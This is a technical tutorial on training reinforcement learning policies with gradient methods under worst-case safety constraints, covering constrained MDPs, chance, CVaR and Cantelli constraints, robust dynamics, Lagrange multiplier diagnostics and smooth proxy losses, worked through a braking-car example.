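# Training reinforcement learning policies by gradient methods to meet worst-case safety constraints

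## Policies, gradients and the worst case

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a series of decisions, where each decision affects the situation the program faces next. The program tries actions and receives scores, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers apply it to robots, driving and electric vehicle charging, where a high average score is not enough because even one bad outcome, such as a car hitting a wall after a thousand good trips, counts as a failure.

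Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints alongside the score, and the strictest ones limit the worst thing the program might do. Most training methods in use follow a gradient, which is the slope of an average. Much of the difficulty in meeting worst-case constraints comes from using the slope of an average to control a worst case.

### The parts of the problem

In a simple example, a car drives towards a stationary obstacle. The *state* is whatever matters for what happens next, here the distance $d$ to the obstacle in metres and the speed $v$ in metres per second. The *action* is how hard to brake, from zero up to a maximum of 5 m/s². A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps the state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. It is usually a neural network, and training changes its parameters $\theta$. Every tenth of a second, the policy produces an action and the car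 moves to a new state. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, this setup is a Markov decision process.

The *reward* is the score for a single step. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2024) uses a version of this car and sets the reward to minus the square of the deceleration, so gentle braking scores better than hard braking. The best policy for that reward alone never brakes, so the obstacle has to be represented by a separate number, the *cost*, which records how badly a step breaks a safety rule, here $d \ge 0$. We set the cost to zero while the rule holds and to the speed of impact if the car hits the obstacle, which ends the run.

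Training looks at sums over a whole run, and it usually shrinks later terms by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The discount keeps the sum finite when a run never ends. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the run stops at the next step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, $\gamma = 0.95$ then corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, which is how long the car needs to stop from 10 m/s. From 20 m/s it needs four seconds, and a collision four seconds ahead adds only 13% of its full value to the discounted cost.

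The *value* of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average discounted reward that follows from it under policy $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same average when the agent takes action $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. Practitioners don't know these values exactly, so they train a second network, the *critic*, to predict them. A cost critic predicts future cost in the same way, which matters for safety because the cost itself stays at zero until the crash.

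### The policy gradient

Let $J(\theta)$ be the average of $R(\tau)$ over runs $\tau$ of the policy. To improve the policy, the trainer moves $\theta$ a small step along the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction in which $J$ rises fastest. This gradient is hard to compute because $\theta$ affects the score only by changing which runs occur, and those also depend on the car's physics, for which the trainer may have no equations.

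OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimisation, gives the standard solution to this problem. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each of the policy's choices, and each of the environment's responses.

$$P(\tau|\theta) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

Because the derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, we have $\nabla_\theta P = P\,\nabla_\theta \log P$. Substituting this into the average gives

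$$\nabla_\theta J = \int \nabla_\theta P(\tau|\theta)\,R(\tau)\,d\tau = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\nabla_\theta \log P(\tau|\theta)\,R(\tau)\big].$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting state and the environment's responses do not contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero, and only the policy's own terms remain:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,R(\tau)\Big].$$

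This is the policy gradient in its log-probability form. We estimate it by running the policy $N$ times and averaging the bracketed expression over the runs. A step along this estimate shifts probability towards the actions that came with high scores.

The raw estimate is very noisy, but two changes reduce the noise without changing the estimate's average. The first replaces $R(\tau)$ with the reward that came after the action, since an action cannot affect what preceded it. The second subtracts a baseline that depends only on the state, usually the critic's estimate of $V^\pi(s_t)$. This leaves the average unchanged because the action probabilities sum to one. Each log-probability is then multiplied by an estimate of the *advantage*, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which measures how much better the action was than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Replacing rewards with costs gives the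 gradient of expected cost.

Programmers usually implement policy gradient methods with a "loss" to minimise, but OpenAI warns that this loss does not measure performance. Its gradient is correct only at the current parameters and on fresh runs, and performance can collapse while the loss keeps falling.

### Which states the average covers

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a version of the formula that makes the averaging over states explicit:

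$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s \mu_\pi(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad \mu_\pi(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s\,|\,\pi).$$

The weight $\mu_\pi(s)$ measures how often the current policy visits state $s$, with earlier visits counting more. Changing $\theta$ also changes these weights, but the gradient formula contains no derivative of $\mu_\pi$, which makes the gradient easy to estimate from samples. A state that the current policy never reaches has zero weight.

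According to *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023), most modern methods depart from the theorem by dropping the factor $\gamma^t$ from the state weights, for stability and lower variance, while keeping the discount inside $Q$. The resulting update is not the gradient of any objective, which is the starting point of *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022).

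*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) gives an example in which the usual policy gradient update favours the worse of two actions. A single parameter governs the policy in every state. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately and eventually leads to a reward of 100, so it is better in both the short and the long term, yet the exact expected update drives the probability of the other action towards one. The example is contrived, but it relies on parameters being shared between states, as they are in any neural network. The usual update is therefore not guaranteed in general to improve even the average return.

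### Constraints on expected cost

The standard way to add safety is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit $b$:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b.$$

There can be several costs, each with its own limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) shows why this form is convenient. Up to a constant factor, expected cost is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's cost times how often the policy visits it. A small problem with known dynamics therefore becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve. This is the right model for wear, fuel or anything else that accumulates.

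A limit on mean cost protects poorly against rare disasters, because a large cost at a low frequency can count the same as a small cost at a high frequency. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but each of those ten episodes has a cost four times the limit. *SteinGate* (2026) likewise objects that many safe runs can offset a few catastrophic ones.

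The car shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Suppose a policy always brakes at 4 m/s², a little under the maximum, because the reward favours gentle braking. Every run starts 15 m from the obstacle, 99% of them at 10 m/s and 1% at 12 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s² takes $v^2/8$ metres, so the slower car stops in 12.5 m. The faster car would need 18 m, so it hits the obstacle at 4.9 m/s. The mean cost per run is about 0.05. If the limit is 0.1, the policy satisfies the CMDP, and the constraint does not require harder braking, even though full braking would have stopped the faster car in 14.4 m. Other forms of constraint prevent some of this offsetting. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), for example, limits the cost at each step, so a low cost at one step cannot offset an excess at another.

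### Safe now and safe from now on

At full braking the car needs $v^2/(2 \times 5) = v^2/10$ metres to stop, which is 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s. A car 15 m away can therefore stop from the lower speed, but at the higher speed it will crash whatever the policy does. Yet both cars satisfy $d \ge 0$ at this moment. In a simulation with 0.1-second steps, the faster car brakes at full force and incurs zero cost for eight steps before it crashes on the ninth.

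Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, give the two ideas separate names. The *safe set* contains the states that satisfy the constraint now. The *feasible set* of a policy contains the states from which that policy satisfies the constraint at every later step, with probability one. A feasible set belongs to a particular policy, and it can grow as training proceeds, as Yang and colleagues observed with their own car. They also prove that every policy's feasible set lies inside a largest one, made up of all the states from which some policy could stay safe. For the car, the policy that always brakes fully reaches this largest set, whose boundary is $d = v^2/10$. (Their brakes are twice as strong, which halves the distance.)

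| Speed, 15 m from the obstacle | Distance needed at 5 m/s² | Distance needed at 4 m/s² | In the largest feasible set? | In the feasible set of the 4 m/s² policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 12.5 m | yes | yes |
| 12 m/s | 14.4 m | 18 m | yes | no |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m | no | no |

Better training can fix the failure from the 12 m/s start. From the 20 m/s start, no policy can prevent a violation, so the only remedy is a policy that never reaches that state. Anyone evaluating a trained policy needs to know which kind of violation occurred.

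In principle, a cost critic could identify the feasible states, because when costs are never negative, the exact expected future cost is zero in those states and positive everywhere else. But a learned critic only approximates this cost, and *BCPPO* (2026), which proposes a method for tail risks, points out that some of the critic's predictions are based on little data because the events are rare.

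### Three meanings of "worst case"

Researchers use the phrase for three different things, and a policy can do well on one and badly on another.

The worst case *over states* is $\max_{s \in S} C^\pi(s)$, the largest expected total cost $C^\pi(s)$ from any starting state $s$ in a set $S$. If $S$ contains every start at 15 m with a speed of up to 12 m/s, the 4 m/s² policy has a worst case of 4.9 m/s.

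The worst case *over inputs* keeps the true state fixed and varies what the policy observes. A real policy receives a measurement that may be noisy or incomplete, and this worst case is the most damage that an error of bounded size can do. For example, a policy might drive a car at 10 m/s and brake fully once the measured distance to an obstacle falls to 11 m. With an accurate sensor, the car stops 1 m short of the obstacle. If the sensor reads 3 m too long, braking starts at a true distance of 8 m and the car hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s.

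The worst case *over dynamics* concerns changes in how the environment responds to the policy's actions. The constraint must hold for every set of dynamics in an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$, so the quantity to constrain is $\max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_C(\pi, P)$. A wet road that halves the maximum braking to 2.5 m/s² doubles the stopping distance. The car that started at 10 m/s, 15 m away, now hits the obstacle at 5 m/s, even with a perfect sensor and full braking. Kushwaha and colleagues assign uncertainty to a neighbouring field, robust reinforcement learning, and explicit limits to safe reinforcement learning, but a car needs to handle both.

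A gradient estimated from sampled runs gives little information about any of these. The first case is states, where the policy crashes only on fast starts, which are one in a hundred. A batch of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no fast start, and then every recorded cost is zero and so is the estimated cost gradient. Bigger batches make this unlikely, but even the exact gradient is the slope of a mean in which fast starts have a weight of only one hundredth, and a start that never occurs in training has no weight at any batch size.

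The policy gradient does not identify worst-case inputs, because it is a derivative with respect to $\theta$, taken at the measurements that occurred. Finding the most harmful measurement requires a derivative with respect to the measurement itself, or some other search. Adding random sensor noise to the training runs is a weak substitute. In the braking example, the harmful error overestimates the distance at every step. An error redrawn at random at every step would usually make the car brake early instead, because a single low reading is enough to trigger braking.

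The dynamics dropped out of the gradient in the derivation above. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the key mathematical point of the policy-gradient theorem, since it lets an agent improve without a model of the world. It also means that the gradient estimate contains no information about how the cost would change on a different road. On a dry road, a policy that stops from 10 m/s with five metres to spare and one that stops with five centimetres to spare both have a cost of zero, but the second earns more reward because it brakes more gently.

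## Writing the safety requirement as a constraint

To train a safe policy, the designer must choose a measure of danger and set a limit on it. For example, "no serious crashes" can become a limit on average damage, on the share of runs with a crash, or on the worst crash, and a policy can meet one of these limits but fail another. The choice also affects how much data training needs and whether any policy can meet the requirement.

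Let $C$ be the total cost of one run. Suppose that under some policy, $C$ is 0 with probability 0.99, 1 with probability 0.009 and 100 with probability 0.001. To keep the comparison simple, we leave out the discount and assume that each run's cost is incurred in a single step, as it is when the car crashes.

### Limits on the total cost of a run

The CMDP limits the expected total cost, $\mathbb{E}[C] \le b$. In the example the mean is 0.109, so the policy meets a limit of 0.2 but not 0.1. This form suits costs that add up across runs, such as an energy bill. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station without using more energy than its battery holds. A mean limit suits that requirement poorly, because a car that averages one full charge per trip will run flat on many trips. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) add in *Utility-Constrained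 Policy Optimization* that the best policy under a mean limit may combine rare catastrophes with too much caution the rest of the time.

A *chance constraint* limits how often the cost exceeds a level $\ell$:

$$P(C > \ell) \le \varepsilon.$$

With $\ell = 0$, the constraint limits the probability of any violation, which is 1% here. It suits requirements where one violation is about as bad as another, such as a robot breaking one of its own parts. The probability doesn't depend on the size of the violation, so it would still be 1% if the worst run had a cost of a million. In finance, the same constraint is a limit on the *value at risk*, the smallest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The policy's value at risk for $\varepsilon = 1\%$ is zero.

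*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs. The worst 1% are the ten runs with any cost, so the CVaR is $109/10 = 10.9$. A formula avoids having to sort the runs:

$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min_\eta\Big(\eta + \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\big]\Big).$$

Setting $\eta = 0$ gives $100 \times 0.109 = 10.9$, and any $\eta$ between 0 and 1 gives the same result. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) formulated both chance and CVaR constraints for Markov decision processes. CVaR suits cases where the severity of bad outcomes matters. As the fraction shrinks, CVaR approaches the maximum, and in the example the CVaR of the worst 0.1% is already 100. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses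 this property to relax a pure worst-case criterion.

The fourth form needs only the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution that has both, and for any $x > 0$:

$$P(C - \mu \ge x) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + x^2}.$$

Setting $x = \ell - \mu$ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives the *Cantelli constraint*:

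$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{1/\varepsilon - 1} \le \ell.$$

Here $\sigma$ is 3.162, so for $\varepsilon = 1\%$ the left-hand side is 31.6. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes this constraint as a substitute for a chance constraint when the tolerated probability of violation is small and most runs have some cost.

Assuming that costs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same mean and variance simplifies the calculation but may underestimate the safety cost, as Yang (2023) warns in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In the example, this assumption would put the CVaR of the worst 1% at 8.5 instead of 10.9 and give a cost of 100 practically no chance of occurring. In a task with a simulated ant robot, Tangri and Calliess found that violations occurred about two million times as often as a Gaussian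 distribution predicted.

### Limits at every state and in every environment

A *state-wise constraint* applies to the immediate cost at every step of every run:

$$c(s_t, a_t) \le w \quad \text{for every state and action that can occur under } \pi.$$

The example policy fails any state-wise limit below 100, because its largest cost at any state is 100. If its worst run had spread the same total cost over 100 steps at 1 each, that run would pass a state-wise limit of 1. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) illustrates state-wise constraints with a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Other typical uses are motor torque limits and a drone's altitude range, which Kushwaha and colleagues list among requirements that must hold at every moment. In the car example, a policy satisfies the state-wise constraint $d \ge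 0$ from a given start exactly when that start lies in the policy's feasible set.

A designer can also limit the total cost $C$ of every run to a budget $\ell$. *Saute RL* (2022) studies this *almost-sure* constraint, $P(C \le \ell) = 1$, which fits the battery better than a constraint on the mean does. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, when costs are never negative, the total stays within the budget exactly when no step costs more than the budget that remains. If a run has accumulated a cost of 20 against a budget of 25, its next step may add at most 5. The policy therefore has to observe the remaining budget as part of its state.

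All of these measures depend on the environment that produced the runs. A *robust constraint* limits the worst case over dynamics, $\max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_C(\pi, P) \le b$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set. Any of the other measures can replace the expected cost $J_C$. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot whose equipment ages after training. The 1,000 runs come from one environment, so they cannot show whether the policy meets a robust constraint. Suppose that environment was a dry road, and that on a wet road the number of runs costing 100 would rise from one to five. The mean cost would rise to 0.509, so a policy that met a limit of 0.2 on the dry road would fail the robust version.

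*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the uncertainty set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. A common construction starts from a simulator, as in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025). For each state and action, the set contains every distribution over next states within a distance $\rho$ of the simulator's.

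The choice of distance strongly affects which models the set contains. Two of the distances that Ganguly and Ghosh cover, the KL divergence and the chi-squared distance, only allow changes in the probabilities of next states that the simulator already produces. If the car's simulator is deterministic, each action leads to a single next state, so a set built this way contains only the dry road, however large $\rho$ is. Total variation distance allows too much, because it lets a small probability move to any state. With $\rho = 0.001$, an adversary could send the car into the obstacle with probability 0.1% at each step. Over 40 steps, the car would crash in almost 4% of runs, whatever the policy does. A range of braking strengths, say from 2.5 to 5 m/s², describes a wet road more accurately than any of these distances does.

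The designer also has to specify when the adversary chooses the dynamics. A *static* adversary fixes them before the run, while a *dynamic* one can change them at every step in response to what has happened so far. Ganguly and Ghosh construct a policy that meets the constraint against a static adversary but violates it against a dynamic one. The difference arises because the best policy may depend on how much cost it has already incurred, and a dynamic adversary can react to that. A constraint that holds against the dynamic adversary also holds against the static one, and for every model in the set.

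### Which limits imply which

The table applies the same three limits to each measure, with $\varepsilon = 1\%$ where a measure needs it.

| Measure | Value for the example policy | Limit of 40 | Limit of 25 | Limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.109 | pass | pass | pass |
| Value at risk (chance constraint) | 0 | pass | pass | pass |
| CVaR of the worst 1% | 10.9 | pass | pass | fail |
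| Cantelli bound | 31.6 | pass | fail | fail |
| Maximum | 100 | fail | fail | fail |

Part of this order holds for every policy. With the same $\ell$ and $\varepsilon$, a policy that meets the Cantelli constraint also meets the CVaR constraint, and one that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint. A limit on CVaR implies the same limit on the mean, since the average of the worst runs is at least the average of all runs. A limit on the maximum implies the same limit on CVaR but does not imply the Cantelli constraint, since for $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ the Cantelli bound is 100.04, slightly more than the highest possible cost.

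CVaR is also related to robust constraints. The CVaR of 10.9 is the highest mean cost an adversary could produce by making any outcome up to 100 times as likely. A CVaR limit therefore gives some protection against wrong probabilities, but none against an outcome that never occurs in training.

A policy can meet a chance constraint even if its mean cost is above the limit $\ell$. The example policy meets one with $\ell = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, although its mean cost is 0.109. A limit on the mean does limit the probability of high costs, because $P(C \ge \ell) \le \mathbb{E}[C]/\ell$ when costs are never negative and $\ell > 0$. For the example policy, this bound shows that at most 0.109% of runs cost 100 or more, close to the true 0.1%. The bound is much looser for runs that cost 1 or more, at 10.9% compared with the true 1%.

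Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use this link to turn a chance constraint into a cumulative one. Let the cost be 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. A run with any violation has at least one unsafe step, so

$$P(\text{any violation}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, the probability of a violation is also at most $\delta$. For a run of $T+1$ steps, this condition limits the expected share of time in unsafe states to $\delta/(T+1)$.

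A policy can, however, meet the required violation probability and still break the cumulative constraint. Suppose the costs in the example count unsafe steps, so that nine runs have one unsafe step and one run has 100. The violation probability is 1%, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.109, about eleven times what the cumulative version allows. Training with the cumulative version would rule out this policy and might produce one with less reward. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss in the best achievable reward is at most $\lambda\,\delta\,T/(T+1)$ if the policy network can represent any policy. Here $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the cumulative problem, which measures how much the best achievable reward rises per unit of loosening the constraint. The possible loss is therefore small when the constraint is easy to satisfy.

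Discounting weakens the guarantee, because it shrinks the cost of late violations. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out by how much. If the discounted version of the constraint holds, the violation probability is at most $\delta\,\kappa$, with

$$\kappa = \frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{(T+1)(1-\gamma)\gamma^{T}}.$$

For a car run of 40 steps with $\gamma = 0.95$, $\kappa$ is 3.2, so a target of 1% guarantees only a limit of 3.2%. For 500 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, the same target guarantees only a limit of 30%. Dividing the allowed cost by $\kappa$ restores the original guarantee but makes the constraint stricter.

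If a violation ends the run, at most one can occur, so the expected number of violations equals the probability that a violation occurs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that an expected-cost constraint and a discounted form of the chance constraint are equivalent in this case. For example, this applies when a car crash ends the run and has a cost of 1 regardless of impact speed.

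If costs are never negative, constraints on the mean, CVaR and the maximum are equivalent at a limit of zero, because each quantity is zero exactly when no violation occurs (with probability one). A chance constraint with $\ell = 0$ is weaker, because it still allows violations in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs. A designer who will accept no violations could write the requirement as an ordinary CMDP with $b = 0$, but this causes trouble in training, for reasons given below in the discussion of badly chosen limits.

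### Data, caution and feasibility

When violations are rare, every measure takes many runs to estimate. Estimating a violation probability of 1% with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 runs. Estimating the mean in the example to the same relative precision takes about 84,000, because one run in 1,000 accounts for 92% of it. A new batch of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no run with cost 100. If such a batch has nine runs with cost 1 and the rest with cost 0, the estimated CVaR is 0.9, the Cantelli bound is 0.95 and the maximum is 1.

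Tangri and Calliess compare how the error grows as the requirement gets stricter. The relative variance of the estimate is proportional to $1/(pN)$ for a chance constraint and $1/(\varepsilon N)$ for CVaR, where $N$ is the number of runs and $p$ the violation probability. For the Cantelli constraint it is proportional to $1/(fN)$, where $f$ is the share of runs with any cost. The Cantelli constraint therefore has a large advantage when nearly every run has some cost, as with energy use. In the 1,000-run example, $f$ is 1%, so the advantage over CVaR disappears.

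Sampled runs alone cannot prove a limit on the maximum, so the designer also needs to know something about the system, such as how it moves or how quickly its dynamics can change. Zhao and colleagues distinguish two ways to guarantee state-wise safety even during training. One relies on detailed prior knowledge of the environment. The other starts from a policy already known to be safe and extends it only as far as new data confirm is safe. Sometimes the safety rule has no formula, and a model has to learn from data which states and actions are safe.

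For a robust constraint, the designer has to choose the uncertainty set, and training can require many samples. The number of samples Ganguly and Ghosh's method needs grows with the fifth power of the run length, so doubling the length requires 32 times as many. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any state.

Stricter forms of the constraint usually reduce reward. Tangri and Calliess trained the ant robot under a constraint that it exceed its energy limit in at most 2% of runs. Their Cantelli method kept violations to 0.2% but earned a reward of only 81. A method that estimated the violation probability directly earned 203 but broke the limit in 3% of runs. Without any constraint, the robot earned 1,321 and broke the limit in 69% of runs. Robust constraints raise the same concern. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it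 treats the environment as an opponent. Less cautious methods consider only a chosen quantile of the possible dynamics.

A requirement can also be so strict that no policy meets it, however long the training. For example, if the road may be wet, no policy can guarantee that the car starting at 10 m/s, 15 m from the obstacle, avoids a crash. The designer could lower the starting speed to 8.6 m/s, or accept impacts at up to 5 m/s, the speed at which the car hits the obstacle under full braking on a wet road.

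The choice of constraint depends first on what the requirement means, and then on what training can handle. Wachi and colleagues note that ready-made software mostly supports limits on total cost, either on average or in every run. Mestres and colleagues wanted to limit the probability of a violation for a humanoid robot and a drone, but training directly on that probability tended to stall. They suspect the signal was too sparse, since each run showed only whether it was safe. They instead trained on a smoothed cumulative cost that implies the probability limit, up to the correction for discounting. When violations are rare, it is sensible to state the requirement as a probability, train on a cumulative cost that implies it, and measure the probability afterwards.

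### Signs of a badly chosen limit

Many methods train on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ as they go:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - b)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the measured cost exceeds the limit and falls once the cost is below it, so its path during training helps to diagnose the limit.

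If the limit is too loose, $\lambda$ falls to zero and stays there, and the policy behaves as if it had no constraint. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports a milder form of this in a language model. With looser limits on harmful content, the model scored higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness.

If no policy can meet the limit, $\lambda$ keeps growing, the cost stays above the limit and the reward collapses. But a growing $\lambda$ does not prove that the limit is impossible to meet. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a one-step problem in which $\lambda$ grows forever because the cost critic fails to identify an unsafe action. No small change to the policy then lowers its predicted cost, however large $\lambda$ gets. Training a policy to minimise cost alone can help find the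 cause. If its cost falls below the limit, the limit is achievable and the problem is elsewhere. If not, either the limit is too tight or the training cannot find a safe policy.

When the limit $b$ is exactly zero, $J_C - b$ is never negative, because costs are never negative, so $\lambda$ can only rise or stay where it is. One early crash permanently raises the penalty on risk, and the policy may become far too cautious. Moghimi and Ávila Pires subtract a small tolerance in their update, which lets $\lambda$ fall again when violations are small enough.

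A designer who has limited the wrong quantity cannot tell this from the multiplier. In a simulated driving task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained one policy with a limit on mean cost and another with a penalty only on cost above the budget. The first policy's mean cost was just under the budget, but its runs often exceeded the budget, sometimes by more than a factor of two. The second had far less excess cost and only slightly less reward. Such overruns show up in a histogram of cost per run but not in a training curve of average cost.

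When the right limit is unclear, the designer can try several and plot reward against cost. This normally requires training a new policy for each limit, but Moghimi and Ávila Pires give the policy the limit as an input, so one trained policy can produce the whole curve. Where the curve is steep, raising the limit slightly increases reward a lot, and where it is flat, the designer can tighten the limit without losing much reward.

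## Turning violations into a loss that can be differentiated

A limit defines which policies are acceptable. Training also requires knowing which small changes to the policy would reduce the violation, and this often can't be determined from a record of violations alone. The usual remedy is to minimise a *proxy loss*, a function that changes gradually with the policy, in place of the true violation.

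### Why violations give poor gradients

The earlier car, which starts 15 m from the obstacle at 12 m/s, crashes if it brakes at 4 m/s², and it still crashes at 4.1 m/s². If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, this small change in braking doesn't change the cost. The derivative of the cost with respect to braking strength is therefore zero everywhere except at 4.8 m/s², the weakest braking that stops the car in time, where the cost jumps and has no derivative.

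Using impact speed as the cost gives a slope, but the slope varies widely with braking. With braking at 4 m/s², impact speed falls at a rate of 3.1 m/s per extra m/s². At 4.79 m/s², just below the 4.8 needed to avoid impact, the rate is 27, and above 4.8 it is zero.

The log-probability form of the policy gradient avoids part of this problem, because it never differentiates the cost. If the policy varies its braking at random, some runs stop in time, and training can make their actions more likely. But this only works if a batch contains both outcomes. When every run crashes, or none does, all the costs are equal and the estimate is only noise.

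A maximum over states or constraints causes a different problem, because its gradient depends only on the largest violation. If two starting states lead to violations of 1.00 and 0.95, a training step may fix the first and make the second worse. A small measurement error can also swap their order, which changes the gradient completely.

Policies that choose from a list of actions have a similar problem. Testing whether the policy's most probable action is safe gives a yes-or-no result, which has no useful derivative. *SafeAdapt* (2026) replaces this test with the total probability of all safe actions. This proxy is smooth, but it can be high even when the most probable action is unsafe. For example, if three safe actions have probability 0.2 each and one unsafe action has 0.4, the safe total is 0.6, yet the most probable action is unsafe. With three safe actions, only a total above 0.75 guarantees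 that the most probable action is safe.

### From a constraint to a graded signal

Hao and colleagues build a proxy, the *Constraint Aggregation Function* (CAF), in steps. They write each constraint as $g_i(x) \le 0$, where $x$ is the state. The car has one constraint, with $g = -d$. The simulation lets the car continue past the obstacle, so $-d$ measures how far it has overshot.

The first step is to take the positive part, $g^+ = \max(g, 0)$, which is zero when the constraint holds and otherwise equals the size of the violation. The final violation is now 3 m when braking at 4 m/s² and 2.6 m at 4.1 m/s², so the signal reflects the benefit of braking harder.

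The positive part has a kink at zero and is flat on the safe side. The second step smooths it with the *softplus* function:

$$\text{sp}(g) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\big(1 + e^{\kappa g}\big).$$

The sharpness $\kappa$ controls how closely the curve follows the positive part. The table uses $\kappa = 10$.

| Distance to the obstacle | Yes-or-no violation | Positive part | Softplus | Slope of softplus |
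|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 m (overshot) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.99 |
| 0 m | 0 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 m | 0 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.007 |
| 5 m | 0 | 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Softplus gives a larger value to a car that stops with five centimetres to spare than to one that stops with five metres to spare, whereas the true violation is zero for both. This means that softplus assigns a small violation even to safe states. The error is largest at the constraint boundary, where it equals $\log 2/\kappa$, or 0.069 for $\kappa = 10$.

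*Zero Collapse* (2026) tested the same substitution at the output of the policy network instead, on tasks where the reward has jumps. Networks with a positive-part output collapsed or stayed at low reward at the learning rates shown, while those with a softplus output kept a high reward. But at some smaller learning rates, the softplus networks made little progress within the training time.

The third step combines several constraints into one number. A smooth substitute for the maximum is the *log-sum-exp*, here in its averaged form:

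$$\frac{1}{\vartheta}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\vartheta z_i}\Big).$$

For violations of 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.33 and the maximum is 1. The averaged log-sum-exp gives 0.45 at sharpness $\vartheta = 1$ and 0.89 at $\vartheta = 10$. It approaches the mean as the sharpness falls towards zero and the maximum as the sharpness grows. Hao and colleagues add one fixed zero to the list:

$$H(x) = \frac{1}{\vartheta}\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{\vartheta g_i^+(x)}\Big) - \frac{1}{\vartheta}\log(m+1).$$

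Two constraints with violations of 0 and 1 therefore give the same 0.45 and 0.89, while three constraints with violations of 0, 0 and 1 give 0.36 and 0.86. $H$ is zero when every constraint holds, provided the violations are computed with the exact positive part.

High sharpness makes the gradient noisy. Each violation $z_i$ contributes a share of the gradient proportional to $e^{\vartheta z_i}$, where $\vartheta$ is the sharpness. With violations of 1.00 and 0.95, the shares are 62% and 38% at sharpness 10, but 99% and 1% at sharpness 100. If an error of 0.1 raises the second violation to 1.05, the two shares swap. This swap changes the gradient moderately at sharpness 10, but replaces nearly all of it at sharpness 100.

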